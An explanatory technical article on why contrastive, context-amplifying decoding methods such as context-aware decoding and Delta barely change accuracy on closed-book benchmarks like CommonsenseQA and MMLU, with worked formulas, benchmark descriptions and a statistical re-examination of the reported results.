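# Why context-dependent hallucination mitigation gives little benefit on closed-book benchmarks such as CommonsenseQA and MMLU

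## Supplied context, stored knowledge and closed-book tests

Some methods reduce a language model's hallucinations, meaning its fluent but false or unsupported statements, by making the output depend more on text supplied in the prompt. Huang and Chen (2025) found in *Delta* that one of these methods lowered accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests that supply no such text.

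Huang and Chen argue that the result occurs because the tests supply no passage, so a model can draw only on its training. Whether that explanation holds depends in part on what the two tests put into the prompt.

### Two sources for an answer

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its output. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learns about the world in training and stores in these weights. *Supplied context* is text in the prompt, beyond the question and its answer options, that bears on the answer, such as an encyclopedia paragraph or a document fetched by a search engine. A model asked when Franklin Roosevelt was born has only its parametric knowledge to draw on, unless the prompt also includes supplied context such as his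 biography.

An answer can therefore contain two kinds of error. A *factuality error* is an output that is false about the world, whatever the prompt contains. A *faithfulness error* is an output that contradicts the supplied context or lacks support in it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) makes much the same distinction, though its faithfulness category also includes ignored instructions and reasoning that contradicts itself.

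A model can easily make one kind of error without the other. Suppose a passage in the prompt wrongly states that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam, and the user asks what the passage gives as the capital. The answer "Dammam" is faithful to the passage but false about the world, while "Riyadh" is true but unfaithful. Alansari and Luqman give a milder example of a true but unfaithful answer, in which a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* names the right author and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be correct, but the reference text does not contain it.

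A method that pulls the output towards the supplied text directly targets faithfulness errors. It can improve factual accuracy only where the supplied text is right and the model would otherwise have got the fact wrong.

### How a model arrives at a token

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes everything so far, the prompt plus whatever it has already generated (call this *z*), and computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

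$$P(y \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{logit}(y \mid z))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\mathrm{logit}(w \mid z))}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce the least likely token here about one time in eleven. Supplied context and parametric knowledge both affect the output through these logits, because the context is part of *z* and the weights determine how the network computes a score from *z*.

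### The exam analogy

The term "closed-book" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). Until then, most question-answering systems either received a passage containing the answer or could search a collection of documents for one. Roberts and colleagues took T5, a family of Google language models, trained it further on question–answer pairs, and then tested it on questions alone. They compared this to a closed-book exam, where a student has to memorise the material beforehand, and compared using a system that can look things up to an open-book exam.

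The results from Roberts and colleagues are good evidence that a language model's weights store usable facts. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, the score rose from 29.1 for the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, to 50.1 for the largest, with 11 billion. Further training the largest model to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised its score to 60.5. Roberts and colleagues also noted that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

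One detail of that experiment matters for everything that follows. TriviaQA comes with documents for each question, and the researchers simply left them out. Closed-book is thus a property of a test *setting*, and the same question can appear in either kind. In a closed-book setting the model receives only the question and any answer options; in an open-book setting it also receives supplied context. (Roberts and colleagues kept "open-book" for systems that search for their own evidence, and treated a ready-made passage as an easier version of the same task. For present purposes both are open-book, since in both the model ends up with relevant text in its input.)

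### CommonsenseQA and MMLU

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) designed *CommonsenseQA* to have questions that are easy for people without any context but hard for machines. They started from ConceptNet, a large graph that links everyday concepts by relations such as "causes" or "at location", and picked out groups of three concepts that have the same relation to a fourth. For example, a waterfall, a bridge and a valley can all be found at a river. A crowdworker then wrote three questions about the river, so that each of the three concepts was the right answer to one question. To make the task harder, the worker added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they made up. Other workers checked the results.

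One question from the river group asks where along a river a person could fill a cup on a sunny day just by holding it upright. The correct answer is a waterfall, and the other options are a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain.

The CommonsenseQA paper reports 12,247 questions, while the splits of the public release, as listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"*, add up to 12,102. According to the card, each record contains an identifier, the question, the ConceptNet concept behind it, the five options and the answer key, but no passage. Answers are scored by accuracy, so guessing earns 20%. People reached 88.9% on a sample of 100 questions, with a majority vote among five respondents, and the best model of 2018 reached 55.9%.

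MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is much broader, with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from freely available online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The test set contains 14,079 of them. The benchmark's stated purpose was to measure what models learn in pretraining, the first phase of training on general text.

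MMLU's scoring procedure leaves the model little room to write anything. The prompt names the subject, gives the question and its options, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's choice. Random guessing scores about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly 90%, a figure that is partly an educated guess, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

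One MMLU question is about the number of chromosomes in human somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body. The correct answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23, the number of *pairs*, with 97.5% confidence. This is a factuality error. It cannot be a faithfulness error because the prompt contained no source text about chromosomes that the answer could contradict.

Both tests require more than recall. Epoch AI's *MMLU* page describes many of the benchmark's questions as requiring recall of facts, application of definitions or light reasoning, and the mathematics and physics questions also require calculation. For the great majority of questions in both tests, the model must draw whatever it needs beyond the question from its weights.

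### SQuAD, where the passage holds the answer

By contrast, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), gives the model a passage and no answer options, and the model must return a stretch of that passage. Its 107,785 question–answer pairs came from crowdworkers, who were shown paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and asked to write up to five questions on each paragraph, highlighting the answers in the text. The two scores are exact match, the share of the model's answers identical to one that a person gave, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

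In one example, the passage describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and the question asks what makes precipitation fall. A large modern model would very likely answer "gravity" without the passage. A model may therefore not need the prompt to answer an open-book question, even though the prompt always contains the answer.

The second version of the dataset is a stricter test of faithfulness. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that look answerable from the passage but are not. One question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the passage mentions but does not name. The passage does name another law, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is a plausible wrong answer. On these questions a model scores 1 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else. A model that gave the treaty's real name from its parametric knowledge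 would score 0 for a true answer, because the passage does not support it. CommonsenseQA and MMLU do not penalise correct answers drawn from parametric knowledge.

### Where "closed-book" gets blurry

MMLU is not entirely closed-book. The example questions that Hendrycks and colleagues print for high school European, US and world history all open by quoting a historical source. The European question quotes the Act of Supremacy of 1534 and asks what can be inferred from it about Parliament's argument, which is effectively reading comprehension. The US question quotes Thomas Paine, writing in 1776, on the miseries that governments inflict, and asks which of four responses to rebellions the Anti-Federalists later condemned as such a misery. Paine's text mentions none of the four rebellions, so the model has to answer from stored knowledge.

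A copy of MMLU on Hugging Face includes a world history question that quotes an ancient text by a commander in the service of a Syrian ruler, with the quotation stored in the same field as the question. Prompt lengths also suggest that history questions include passages. In statistics from EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, the average European history prompt is ten times as long as the average conceptual physics prompt and nearly four times as long as the average high school computer science prompt, although worked examples with their own passages probably account for much of the difference.

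These passages count as supplied context, so a method that strengthens the influence of context could help with the questions that use them. But there are too few of them to affect the overall score much. European history has 165 questions, so a gain of ten percentage points in that subject would raise the MMLU total by about 0.12 points. Huang and Chen report a single accuracy figure for the whole of MMLU, which would not reveal an effect that small.

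Long closed-book questions can also supply context that a model might misread. A question in Professional Medicine describes a man who has had thyroid surgery, lists his calcium, albumin and hormone levels, and asks which blood vessel the surgeons damaged. The prompt gives the details of the case, but the model must recall the anatomy. The setting counts as closed-book because the case is part of the question, yet a model could still misread the calcium level and make an error much like a faithfulness error.

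Evaluators often place a few solved questions from the same subject before the one they want answered. In MMLU's original experiments, GPT-3 scored about 37.7% with no examples and 43.9% with five. The examples changed the model's answers but contained no evidence about the question being asked, so a prompt that includes them still counts as closed-book. Delta masks prompt tokens at random, regardless of their content, so it will mask worked examples along with the rest of the prompt.

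The answer options are the hardest case because they contain the right answer word for word, as a SQuAD passage does. They also carry a lot of information. When Talmor and colleagues replaced their carefully chosen wrong options with random ConceptNet entries, their best model's accuracy on the same questions rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. But unlike a passage, a list of options asserts nothing. A SQuAD paragraph stating that rain falls under gravity gives a model grounds for answering "gravity", whereas a list of waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain gives it no grounds for choosing one over the others. A model that picks "bridge" has not contradicted the list, so making it more faithful to the list would not move it towards the correct answer, "waterfall".

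## What the methods compute when there is no context

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is the easiest of these methods to analyse because the context is a separate term in its formula. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Trusting Your Evidence* for cases where a model's answer follows its training data even though the prompt contradicts them. In their example, the prompt contains a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, followed by a question about how many World Cups Argentina has won. LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023, outputs "Two", partly because its training data are out of date.

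### Context-aware decoding

CAD is a kind of *contrastive decoding*, which means choosing tokens by subtracting the logits of a deliberately weakened run of the model from those of the normal run. In CAD, the weakened run lacks the supplied context. Let *c* be the context, and let *q* be the question together with anything the model has already written. The ratio of P(*y* | *c*, *q*) to P(*y* | *q*) measures how much more likely the context makes a token *y*. (Its logarithm is called *pointwise mutual information*.) Shi and colleagues raise this ratio to a power *a*, which sets the strength of the method, and multiply the ordinary probability by the result:

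$$P_{\mathrm{CAD}}(y) \propto P(y \mid c, q)\left(\frac{P(y \mid c, q)}{P(y \mid q)}\right)^{a}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Within one run, a token's log probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. Since only the gaps between logits matter, those constants drop out, which leaves

$$\mathrm{adjusted}(y) = (1+a)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid c, q) - a\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid q)$$

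The same expression can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{adjusted}(y) = \mathrm{logit}(y \mid c, q) + a\,[\mathrm{logit}(y \mid c, q) - \mathrm{logit}(y \mid q)]$$

The bracket is the change that the context makes to the token's logit. CAD adds *a* times that change to the ordinary logit, so setting *a* to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues set *a* to 0.5 for summarising news articles and to 1 for questions where the document conflicts with what the model learned in training.

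Here is the World Cup question with invented logits and *a* = 1:

| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the document | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Logit without the document | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Change the document makes | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Adjusted score | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The document has already moved both scores in the right direction, but not far enough to make "Three" the answer. CAD moves them further in the same direction, which changes the answer to "Three". If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "Three" would rise from 38% to 82%. Any value of *a* above 0.25 would change the answer in this example.

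The formula works just as well when the document is wrong. To make the NQ-Swap test, researchers took real search queries and supporting documents, replaced the answer in each document with a random name, and counted that name as correct. CAD raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 9.6 to 37.7 on NQ-Swap and from 23.8 to 34.0 on the unaltered questions and documents. These large gains are a poor guide to what CAD would add to a current model, because they come from models of 2023 and earlier that often ignored the prompt. Even among these older models, the largest FLAN-T5, a Google model whose training had included the unaltered questions, gained only 4.1 points on NQ-Swap and lost 3.0 on the original version.

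### Taking the context away

In a closed-book test there is no *c*, so the normal run and the weakened run receive the same input and produce the same logits. The formula then gives

$$(1+a)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid q) - a\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid q) = \mathrm{logit}(y \mid q)$$

On a closed-book question, CAD computes the same probabilities as ordinary decoding for every token and every value of *a*, but uses twice the computation. Variants that adapt *a* to the input therefore don't change the output either. Shi and colleagues note in a footnote that CAD also leaves the output unchanged when a context is present but has no bearing on the next token, because the probabilities with and without it are equal.

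The result depends on what the user calls context. MemoTrap, one of the tests in *Trusting Your Evidence*, asks the model to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, for instance to finish "Better late than" with "early". There is no document, so Shi and colleagues treated the instruction as *c* and the opening of the proverb as *q*. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score rose from 25.8 to 50.6. Someone could similarly treat part of a closed-book question as the context and subtract a run without it. The contrast would then no longer be zero, but it might not help.

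Some methods decide which tokens to favour by using attention, the mechanism by which the network weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They have the same limit as CAD. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calculates each context token's share of the model's attention to the context. A small classifier uses these shares to identify the tokens that the model seems to be using, and the method raises their probabilities, more strongly when the model is uncertain. The calculation excludes the question's tokens, and only tokens in the context can get an increase, so every increase is zero when there is no context.

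*Context-Fidelity Boosting*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), adds a bonus directly to the logits of tokens that occur in the source passage. Its simplest version gives them all the same bonus, while a more elaborate one gives more to tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the passage. If there is no passage, no token qualifies. Treating the list of answer options as the passage would not rescue the simplest version, because the letters A, B, C and D would all get the same bonus and keep their order. (Methods that alter attention heads inside the network, such as the retrieval heads that copy text from the prompt, have no such built-in zero, because those heads can also act on the question.)

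### Delta subtracts a damaged question

Delta uses the same arithmetic as CAD with a different weakened run. Huang and Chen replace 70% of the prompt's tokens, chosen at random, with a placeholder, and set *a* to 0.3. With *z* again standing for everything the model has received and written so far, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{adjusted}(y) = 1.3\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid z) - 0.3\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid \mathrm{mask}(z))$$

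The paper's example is a prompt that asks for the colour of a moldy banana. If the mask hides "moldy", the model is likely to rely on what it has learned about bananas in general and give "yellow" a high score. Subtracting part of that score makes "yellow" less likely and "brown" more likely.

In this example, the hidden word is evidence about the answer. On a closed-book test, Delta masks tokens in the question, and in the options if the prompt lists them. A 20-token question loses 14 tokens. The masked and normal runs therefore have different inputs, so their logits will generally differ and the contrast does not vanish. Huang and Chen consider this an advantage over CAD because Delta could in theory apply to any text. On a closed-book question, however, Delta amplifies the effect of the question's own words, which the normal run has already taken into account.

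### Which answers Delta can change

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test changes only if a different option comes out on top. Suppose option A wins in the normal run, with option B behind it by *d* logits. In the masked run B is behind A by *m* logits, where *m* is negative if B is ahead. After the adjustment, B's deficit is 1.3*d* − 0.3*m*. B overtakes A only if this is below zero, that is, if

$$d < \frac{0.3}{1.3}\,m \approx 0.23\,m$$

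So under greedy decoding, a choice between two options changes only if the losing option's deficit in the normal run is less than about 23% of its deficit in the masked run. If B trails A by 1.0 in the masked run, a normal-run deficit of 0.2 is small enough for the answer to flip, but 0.3 is not. With more than two options, any rival must meet the same condition to replace A.

Under this condition, A can lose first place to B only if the model scored A well ahead of B with most of the question masked, and by a much wider margin than with the whole question visible. If the masked run scores the two options equally or puts B ahead, Delta keeps A on top.

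For the most part, only near-ties can flip. If the masked run splits the probability between the two options 73 to 27, a gap of one logit, the answer flips only when the normal run's split is closer than about 56 to 44. If the masked split is 98 to 2, the answer flips at any normal split closer than about 72 to 28, which includes some that are not near-ties. But a model that sees under a third of a question is unlikely to favor one answer so strongly unless it is biased toward a particular letter or phrase.

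Delta also applies a *plausibility constraint*, a rule that discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Huang and Chen set the fraction at one tenth, so the rule discards B if its logit is more than about 2.3 below the top token's. The constraint never removes the top token, so by itself it cannot change a greedy answer. It can change sampled answers even without any contrast, because it removes unlikely tokens that sampling would sometimes pick.

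GPT-3's mistake about chromosomes is an example of a confident error that Delta could not correct. GPT-3 was 97.5% confident in 23, so every other option was at least 3.66 logits behind. Delta's subtraction would change that answer only if the masked run favoured 23 over the right answer by odds of nearly eight million to one. Even then, the plausibility constraint would already have discarded the right answer.

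A model's answer is also least stable when its two leading options are nearly tied. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on the same multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, and compared questions whose answer changed with the order to questions whose answer did not. In the typical case, a randomly chosen unstable question had a smaller gap between its two leading options than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. Delta would probably change answers on much the same questions, where reordering the options might have changed the answer too.

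### The argument in premises

The usual explanation for the lack of benefit on closed-book tests can be written as a short argument:

1. The method works by amplifying the difference that supplied context makes to the logits.
2. A closed-book prompt contains no supplied context.
3. Therefore the method has nothing relevant to amplify.

The argument is sound for CAD. Premise 1 restates the formula, and premise 2 is true of both benchmarks except for the few MMLU questions that quote a passage. On all other questions, the predicted change in accuracy is exactly zero.

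Premise 1 is false for Delta, which amplifies the effect of whatever tokens the mask hides, whether or not they come from supplied context. The absence of supplied context therefore does not by itself imply that Delta will have no effect. The argument also needs the premise that amplifying the influence of the question's own words does not systematically favour the right answer.

Subtracting one run from the other will not produce a fact the model has never learned, such as the number of chromosomes in a human cell, because both runs use the same weights. Subtraction might help, though, when the model has the relevant knowledge but a preference unrelated to the question hides it. A run given little or none of the question might reveal that preference, and subtracting that run could then bring out the right answer.

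### Removing a bias towards some options

This has worked on CommonsenseQA. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question from the test in which a person wants to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", and the wrong ones include "puddle". A model might give most of its probability to "bathtub", which fits the question but is not on the list. The rare phrase "whirlpool bath" can then end up less probable than "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition* because different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability.

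Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a stock phrase with no question in it, "? the answer is:". In logarithms this is a subtraction, and the result is the same pointwise mutual information that appears in CAD, with the question in place of the context. The subtraction is much stronger than Delta's. Relative to the normal run, the weakened run has a weight of 0.23 in Delta, 0.5 in CAD with *a* = 1, and 1 here. The correction therefore changes the answer whenever a losing option trails by less in log-probability after the question than after the stock phrase alone.

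The gains were substantial. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA for four sizes of GPT-3, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| GPT-3 parameters | Highest probability | With the correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 33.2% | 44.7% | 11.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 40.0% | 50.3% | 10.3 |
| 13 billion | 48.8% | 58.5% | 9.7 |
| 175 billion | 61.0% | 66.7% | 5.7 |

These prompts contained no passage, so the results show that contrastive methods can help on closed-book questions. Given only the stock phrase, GPT-3 rated the right option most likely just 16 to 17% of the time, slightly less often than chance would predict. Subtracting the scores from the stock phrase can therefore help, because it penalizes options that are wrong more often than chance.

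*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies a similar contrast more widely. Its weakened run starts at the last token of the prompt, so nearly the whole prompt serves as the context. The paper reports better results across a group of standard tests that includes closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning. Its most striking result, 81% on LAMBADA for the smallest LLaMA, is less relevant here because LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage given in the prompt.

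The gain is more certain than the explanation that competing wordings cause it. To test that explanation, Holtzman and colleagues took COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, and reversed it so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option. All their main scoring methods then did equally well, and they took this as evidence that competition had been the problem. But with only one sentence to score, the correction divides every option's score by the same number, so it cannot change the choice, whatever the cause of the gain. Choosing the highest probability did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for four of the eight models, and worse for three.

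### When the prompt lists the options

In those CommonsenseQA prompts, the researchers scored each option as a possible continuation of the question, without showing GPT-3 the full list. MMLU's standard prompt lists the options, so "bathtub" is no longer a natural reply.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested the same correction both ways on six models, using 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and 1,140 from MMLU. The table shows the two strongest models' accuracy before and after the correction, with no worked examples in the prompt. Both models are *instruction-tuned*, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions.

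| Model and test | Options hidden | Options listed with letters |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, CommonsenseQA | 62.8 → 66.6 | 79.4 → 76.0 |
| text-davinci-003, MMLU | 44.9 → 50.7 | 63.8 → 54.0 |
| FLAN-T5, CommonsenseQA | 68.0 → 75.2 | 87.2 → 69.2 |
| FLAN-T5, MMLU | 34.0 → 39.0 | 53.9 → 37.4 |

The correction helped in all four cases when the options were hidden and hurt in all four when they were listed. With the options listed, the best uncorrected scores were well above the best corrected ones, though FLAN-T5's training included CommonsenseQA, which inflates its scores on that test. One exception to the pattern is OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the correction raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's score from 31.2% to 42.8% even with lettered options.

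Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when surface form competition could change a model's answer. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if the whole 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45 and still lose. Competition cannot change the answer if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. With lettered options, FLAN-T5 met this condition on about 99% of the questions in both tests. The subtraction therefore had almost no competition to correct and could do little except add error.

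A variation closer to Delta kept the answer options in the subtracted run and removed only the question. It did worse than leaving the options out. Delta's masked run keeps a random 30% or so of the whole prompt, including the options. Because Delta gives the subtracted run a much smaller weight, it should do less damage than a full subtraction, but it also has less power to correct a real bias.

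Lettered options introduce a different bias, because models tend to prefer particular letters whatever the options say. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference for each letter from a small sample of questions, then divided it out on the rest. Before the correction, moving every right answer to the same letter could shift accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average, depending on the letter. The correction cut this to 9.6 points, but overall accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, because favouring a letter helps on some questions and hurts on others, so most of the effect cancels out. The models in the study included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Huang and Chen used for Delta.

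Correcting a preference for the content of certain options may help more than correcting a preference for certain letters or positions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a bias towards well-known names and things. On questions designed to expose this bias, a correction based on popularity clearly beat one based on letters or positions. That result is little guide to the gain on CommonsenseQA or MMLU, but it shows that a correction has to target the right bias. Delta's masked run is poorly suited to this because its logits mix any preference for a letter or a famous name with the effect of whichever words happen to be left unmasked, and the subtraction cannot separate them.

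## The Delta experiment on CommonsenseQA and MMLU

Huang and Chen published their results for Delta in February 2025. They tested only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, with its weights compressed to about 4 bits each. They used the 70% mask, *a* = 0.3 and the plausibility threshold of one tenth in every test, with the end-of-text token as the placeholder.

They expected significant improvements on SQuAD v1.1, SQuAD v2, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia), which they described as tests that include context. For CommonsenseQA and MMLU, they anticipated "limited performance gains". This prediction follows from the design of the method, but it appeared in the same paper as the results, so outsiders cannot check that it was made before the results were known.

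The table gives accuracy for CommonsenseQA and MMLU and exact match for the other tests, all in percent. The sampled runs used a temperature of 1, so the model drew tokens from its probabilities without first sharpening or flattening them.

| Test | Decoding | Plain | Delta | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | not stated | 75.51 | 75.27 | −0.25 |
| MMLU | not stated | 65.93 | 65.64 | −0.29 |
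| SQuAD v1.1 | greedy | 58.82 | 61.82 | +3.00 |
| SQuAD v1.1 | sampled | 57.51 | 61.95 | +4.44 |
| SQuAD v2 | greedy | 41.33 | 47.81 | +6.48 |
| SQuAD v2 | sampled | 40.09 | 46.21 | +6.11 |
| TriviaQA | greedy | 48.27 | 48.13 | −0.14 |
| TriviaQA | sampled | 35.39 | 43.23 | +7.84 |
| Natural Questions | greedy | 14.88 | 14.57 | −0.30 |
| Natural Questions | sampled | 9.25 | 11.80 | +2.55 |

The prediction held for CommonsenseQA, MMLU and both versions of SQuAD. It failed for TriviaQA and Natural Questions under greedy decoding, where Delta did slightly worse than plain decoding, much as it did on CommonsenseQA and MMLU.

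### How small the two declines are

Huang and Chen give their percentages to five decimal places, which is enough to recover the number of right answers. The CommonsenseQA scores fit the 1,221 questions of the public validation set, with 922 right answers for plain decoding and 919 for Delta, a drop of 3. The MMLU scores fit the 14,042 test questions of the public release (slightly fewer than the 14,079 in the original MMLU paper), with 9,258 right answers for plain decoding and 9,217 for Delta, a drop of 41.

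Both runs answered the same questions, so they can be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. If Delta has no real tendency to help or harm, each of these questions is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

The decline on CommonsenseQA cannot be statistically significant, whatever happened on individual questions. The evidence of harm would be strongest if exactly three questions changed and all three were losses. Even then, the *p*-value would be 0.25 (the chance that three fair coins all land the same way up), far above the usual threshold of 0.05. If more questions changed, say 20 losses and 17 gains, the evidence would be weaker still.

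The MMLU decline might be. If *n* questions changed between right and wrong, the gap between losses and gains has a standard deviation of √*n* under the coin-toss assumption. A gap of 41 is significant at the 5% level only if

$$\frac{41}{\sqrt{n}} > 1.96, \quad \text{that is, if } n < 438$$

That is about 3% of the test. With 437 changes, for example, there would be 239 losses and 198 gains. Huang and Chen do not report how many answers changed. Delta mostly changes near-ties, so the number may be fairly small, but it could easily be above or below 438.

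The results are stronger evidence that Delta gives little benefit than that it does harm. Even if 2,000 MMLU questions, one in seven, changed between right and wrong, the 95% confidence interval for Delta's effect would run from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.3. With fewer changes, the interval would be narrower. A gain of even half a point on MMLU is therefore unlikely for this model and these settings. The CommonsenseQA estimate is much less precise because the benchmark has so few questions. If 100 of them changed, the interval would run from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.4.

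These intervals don't include the variation between runs of Delta. Delta masks tokens at random, so a second run would change a somewhat different set of answers, and Huang and Chen report only one score for each test and method.

### Where the SQuAD gains come from

On SQuAD v1.1, Delta with greedy decoding gave 317 more exact matches out of 10,570 questions. F1, which gives partial credit, rose by 1.0 point, a third as much as exact match. This suggests that many of the new exact matches were answers that were already nearly right. If the model answers "under gravity" where the annotators wrote "gravity", it scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. Dropping the extra word raises exact match by 1 and F1 by 0.33. Trimming answers this way improves the benchmark score but has little to do with hallucination.

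Huang and Chen report SQuAD v2's answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Under greedy decoding, the whole of Delta's gain came from the unanswerable ones:

| SQuAD v2, greedy decoding | Plain | Delta | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (5,945 questions) | 23.6% | 38.2% | +864 |
| Answerable (5,928 questions) | 59.1% | 57.5% | −95 |

With sampling, the model gained 702 right answers on unanswerable questions and 24 on answerable ones. (The paper's text swaps the labels, crediting the sampled runs with the larger gain on unanswerable questions.)

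Delta may help the model notice when a passage does not support an answer. It may also just make the model more likely to decline in general, which would help because the plain model declined far too rarely. Some evidence supports the second explanation. On SQuAD v1.1, where every question has an answer, Delta raised exact match by 3 points. On the answerable half of SQuAD v2, which asks the same kind of question, exact match fell by 1.6 points, as it would if Delta had made the model decline some questions it could have answered.

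Still, the shift was selective. Delta fixed 19% of the unanswerable questions that the plain model had got wrong. If it had also turned 19% of the right answers on answerable questions into refusals, the model would have lost about 670 of them, but the net loss was 95. However, making a model more willing to decline would also have a selective effect, since a model is probably less confident when the passage contains no answer. A useful control would be a prompt that urges the model to decline when in doubt, without any contrast, but Huang and Chen did not run one.

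The mask might cause such a shift by hiding most of the instruction that allows the model to decline. Subtracting the masked run would then amplify the effects of both the instruction and the passage. Nobody has tested this explanation. Declining more readily could not have raised the score on CommonsenseQA or MMLU, because every question requires a choice.

### TriviaQA and Natural Questions

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Delta helped only when the model sampled its answers. Sampling cut the plain model's score on TriviaQA from 48.3 to 35.4, and Delta raised it to 43.2. On Natural Questions, sampling cut the score from 14.9 to 9.3, and Delta raised it to 11.8. Delta recovered about 61% of the loss on TriviaQA and 45% on Natural Questions. A user who wanted the most correct answers would have done better to turn off sampling and leave Delta out, which would also have halved the computation.

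It is also doubtful that Natural Questions was an open-book test in this experiment. Three of its four scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 3,610, and the fourth would too if one of its digits were a misprint. NQ-Open, a version of the dataset that researchers usually run without passages, has exactly 3,610 test questions. The score of 15%, against 59% on SQuAD v1.1, also suggests that the model had no passages, although Natural Questions is a harder test. Huang and Chen describe the dataset as one with context and link to no code that would show how they ran it, so this remains an inference. The TriviaQA scores fit 17,944 questions, but this doesn't show whether the model was given documents, because researchers can run the same questions with or without them.

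If TriviaQA and Natural Questions were closed-book, the greedy results would form a simple pattern, with gains on the two tests that supply a passage and tiny declines on the four that do not. But the sampled gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions would need an explanation other than supplied context.

### How the plausibility constraint changes sampling

Huang and Chen argue that sampling sometimes picks tokens with low logits, which makes hallucination more likely, and that Delta helps by lowering the logits of hallucinated tokens. A simpler possibility is that Delta helps through its plausibility constraint, which also stops the model from picking unlikely tokens and would do so without any contrast.

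The constraint goes back to *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which contrasted a large language model with a smaller one. The constraint rules out implausible tokens that subtraction alone can favour. For example, if a token has a probability of one in 100,000 in the normal run and one in 100 million in the weakened run, the ratio favours it by a thousand to one, even though it is very unlikely in both. The original method chose its text by search, so the constraint had no random sampling to affect.

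The constraint can make a difference with sampling. Suppose the right token has a probability of 60%, one rival has 20%, and the other 20% is scattered over hundreds of tokens. Plain sampling picks the right token 60% of the time. If the threshold is one tenth of the top token's probability, the constraint discards every token below 6%. This removes the scattered tokens and raises the right token's probability to 75%. If the rival had only 5%, the constraint would discard it too, and sampling would pick the right token every time, as greedy decoding does. Small risks also add up over an answer. With a 10% risk of a bad token at each of five steps, the chance of avoiding one at all five is only 59%.

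The subtraction can have a similar effect. If the masked run scores the surviving tokens about equally, Delta's formula in effect multiplies the normal logits by 1.3, which is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.77. In the example, this would raise the right token's probability from 75% to 81%. Both effects can occur even if the masked run contains no information about hallucinations.

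Running the constraint with *a* = 0, which removes the contrast, would separate these effects. On SQuAD v1.1 with sampling, Huang and Chen varied *a* from 0.1 to 0.5 and the mask from 30% to 70%, but kept the constraint at the same threshold. Every combination beat plain sampling, and the exact match scores had a standard deviation of only 0.66 points. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the same results would also be expected if the unchanged constraint supplied a good part of the gain.

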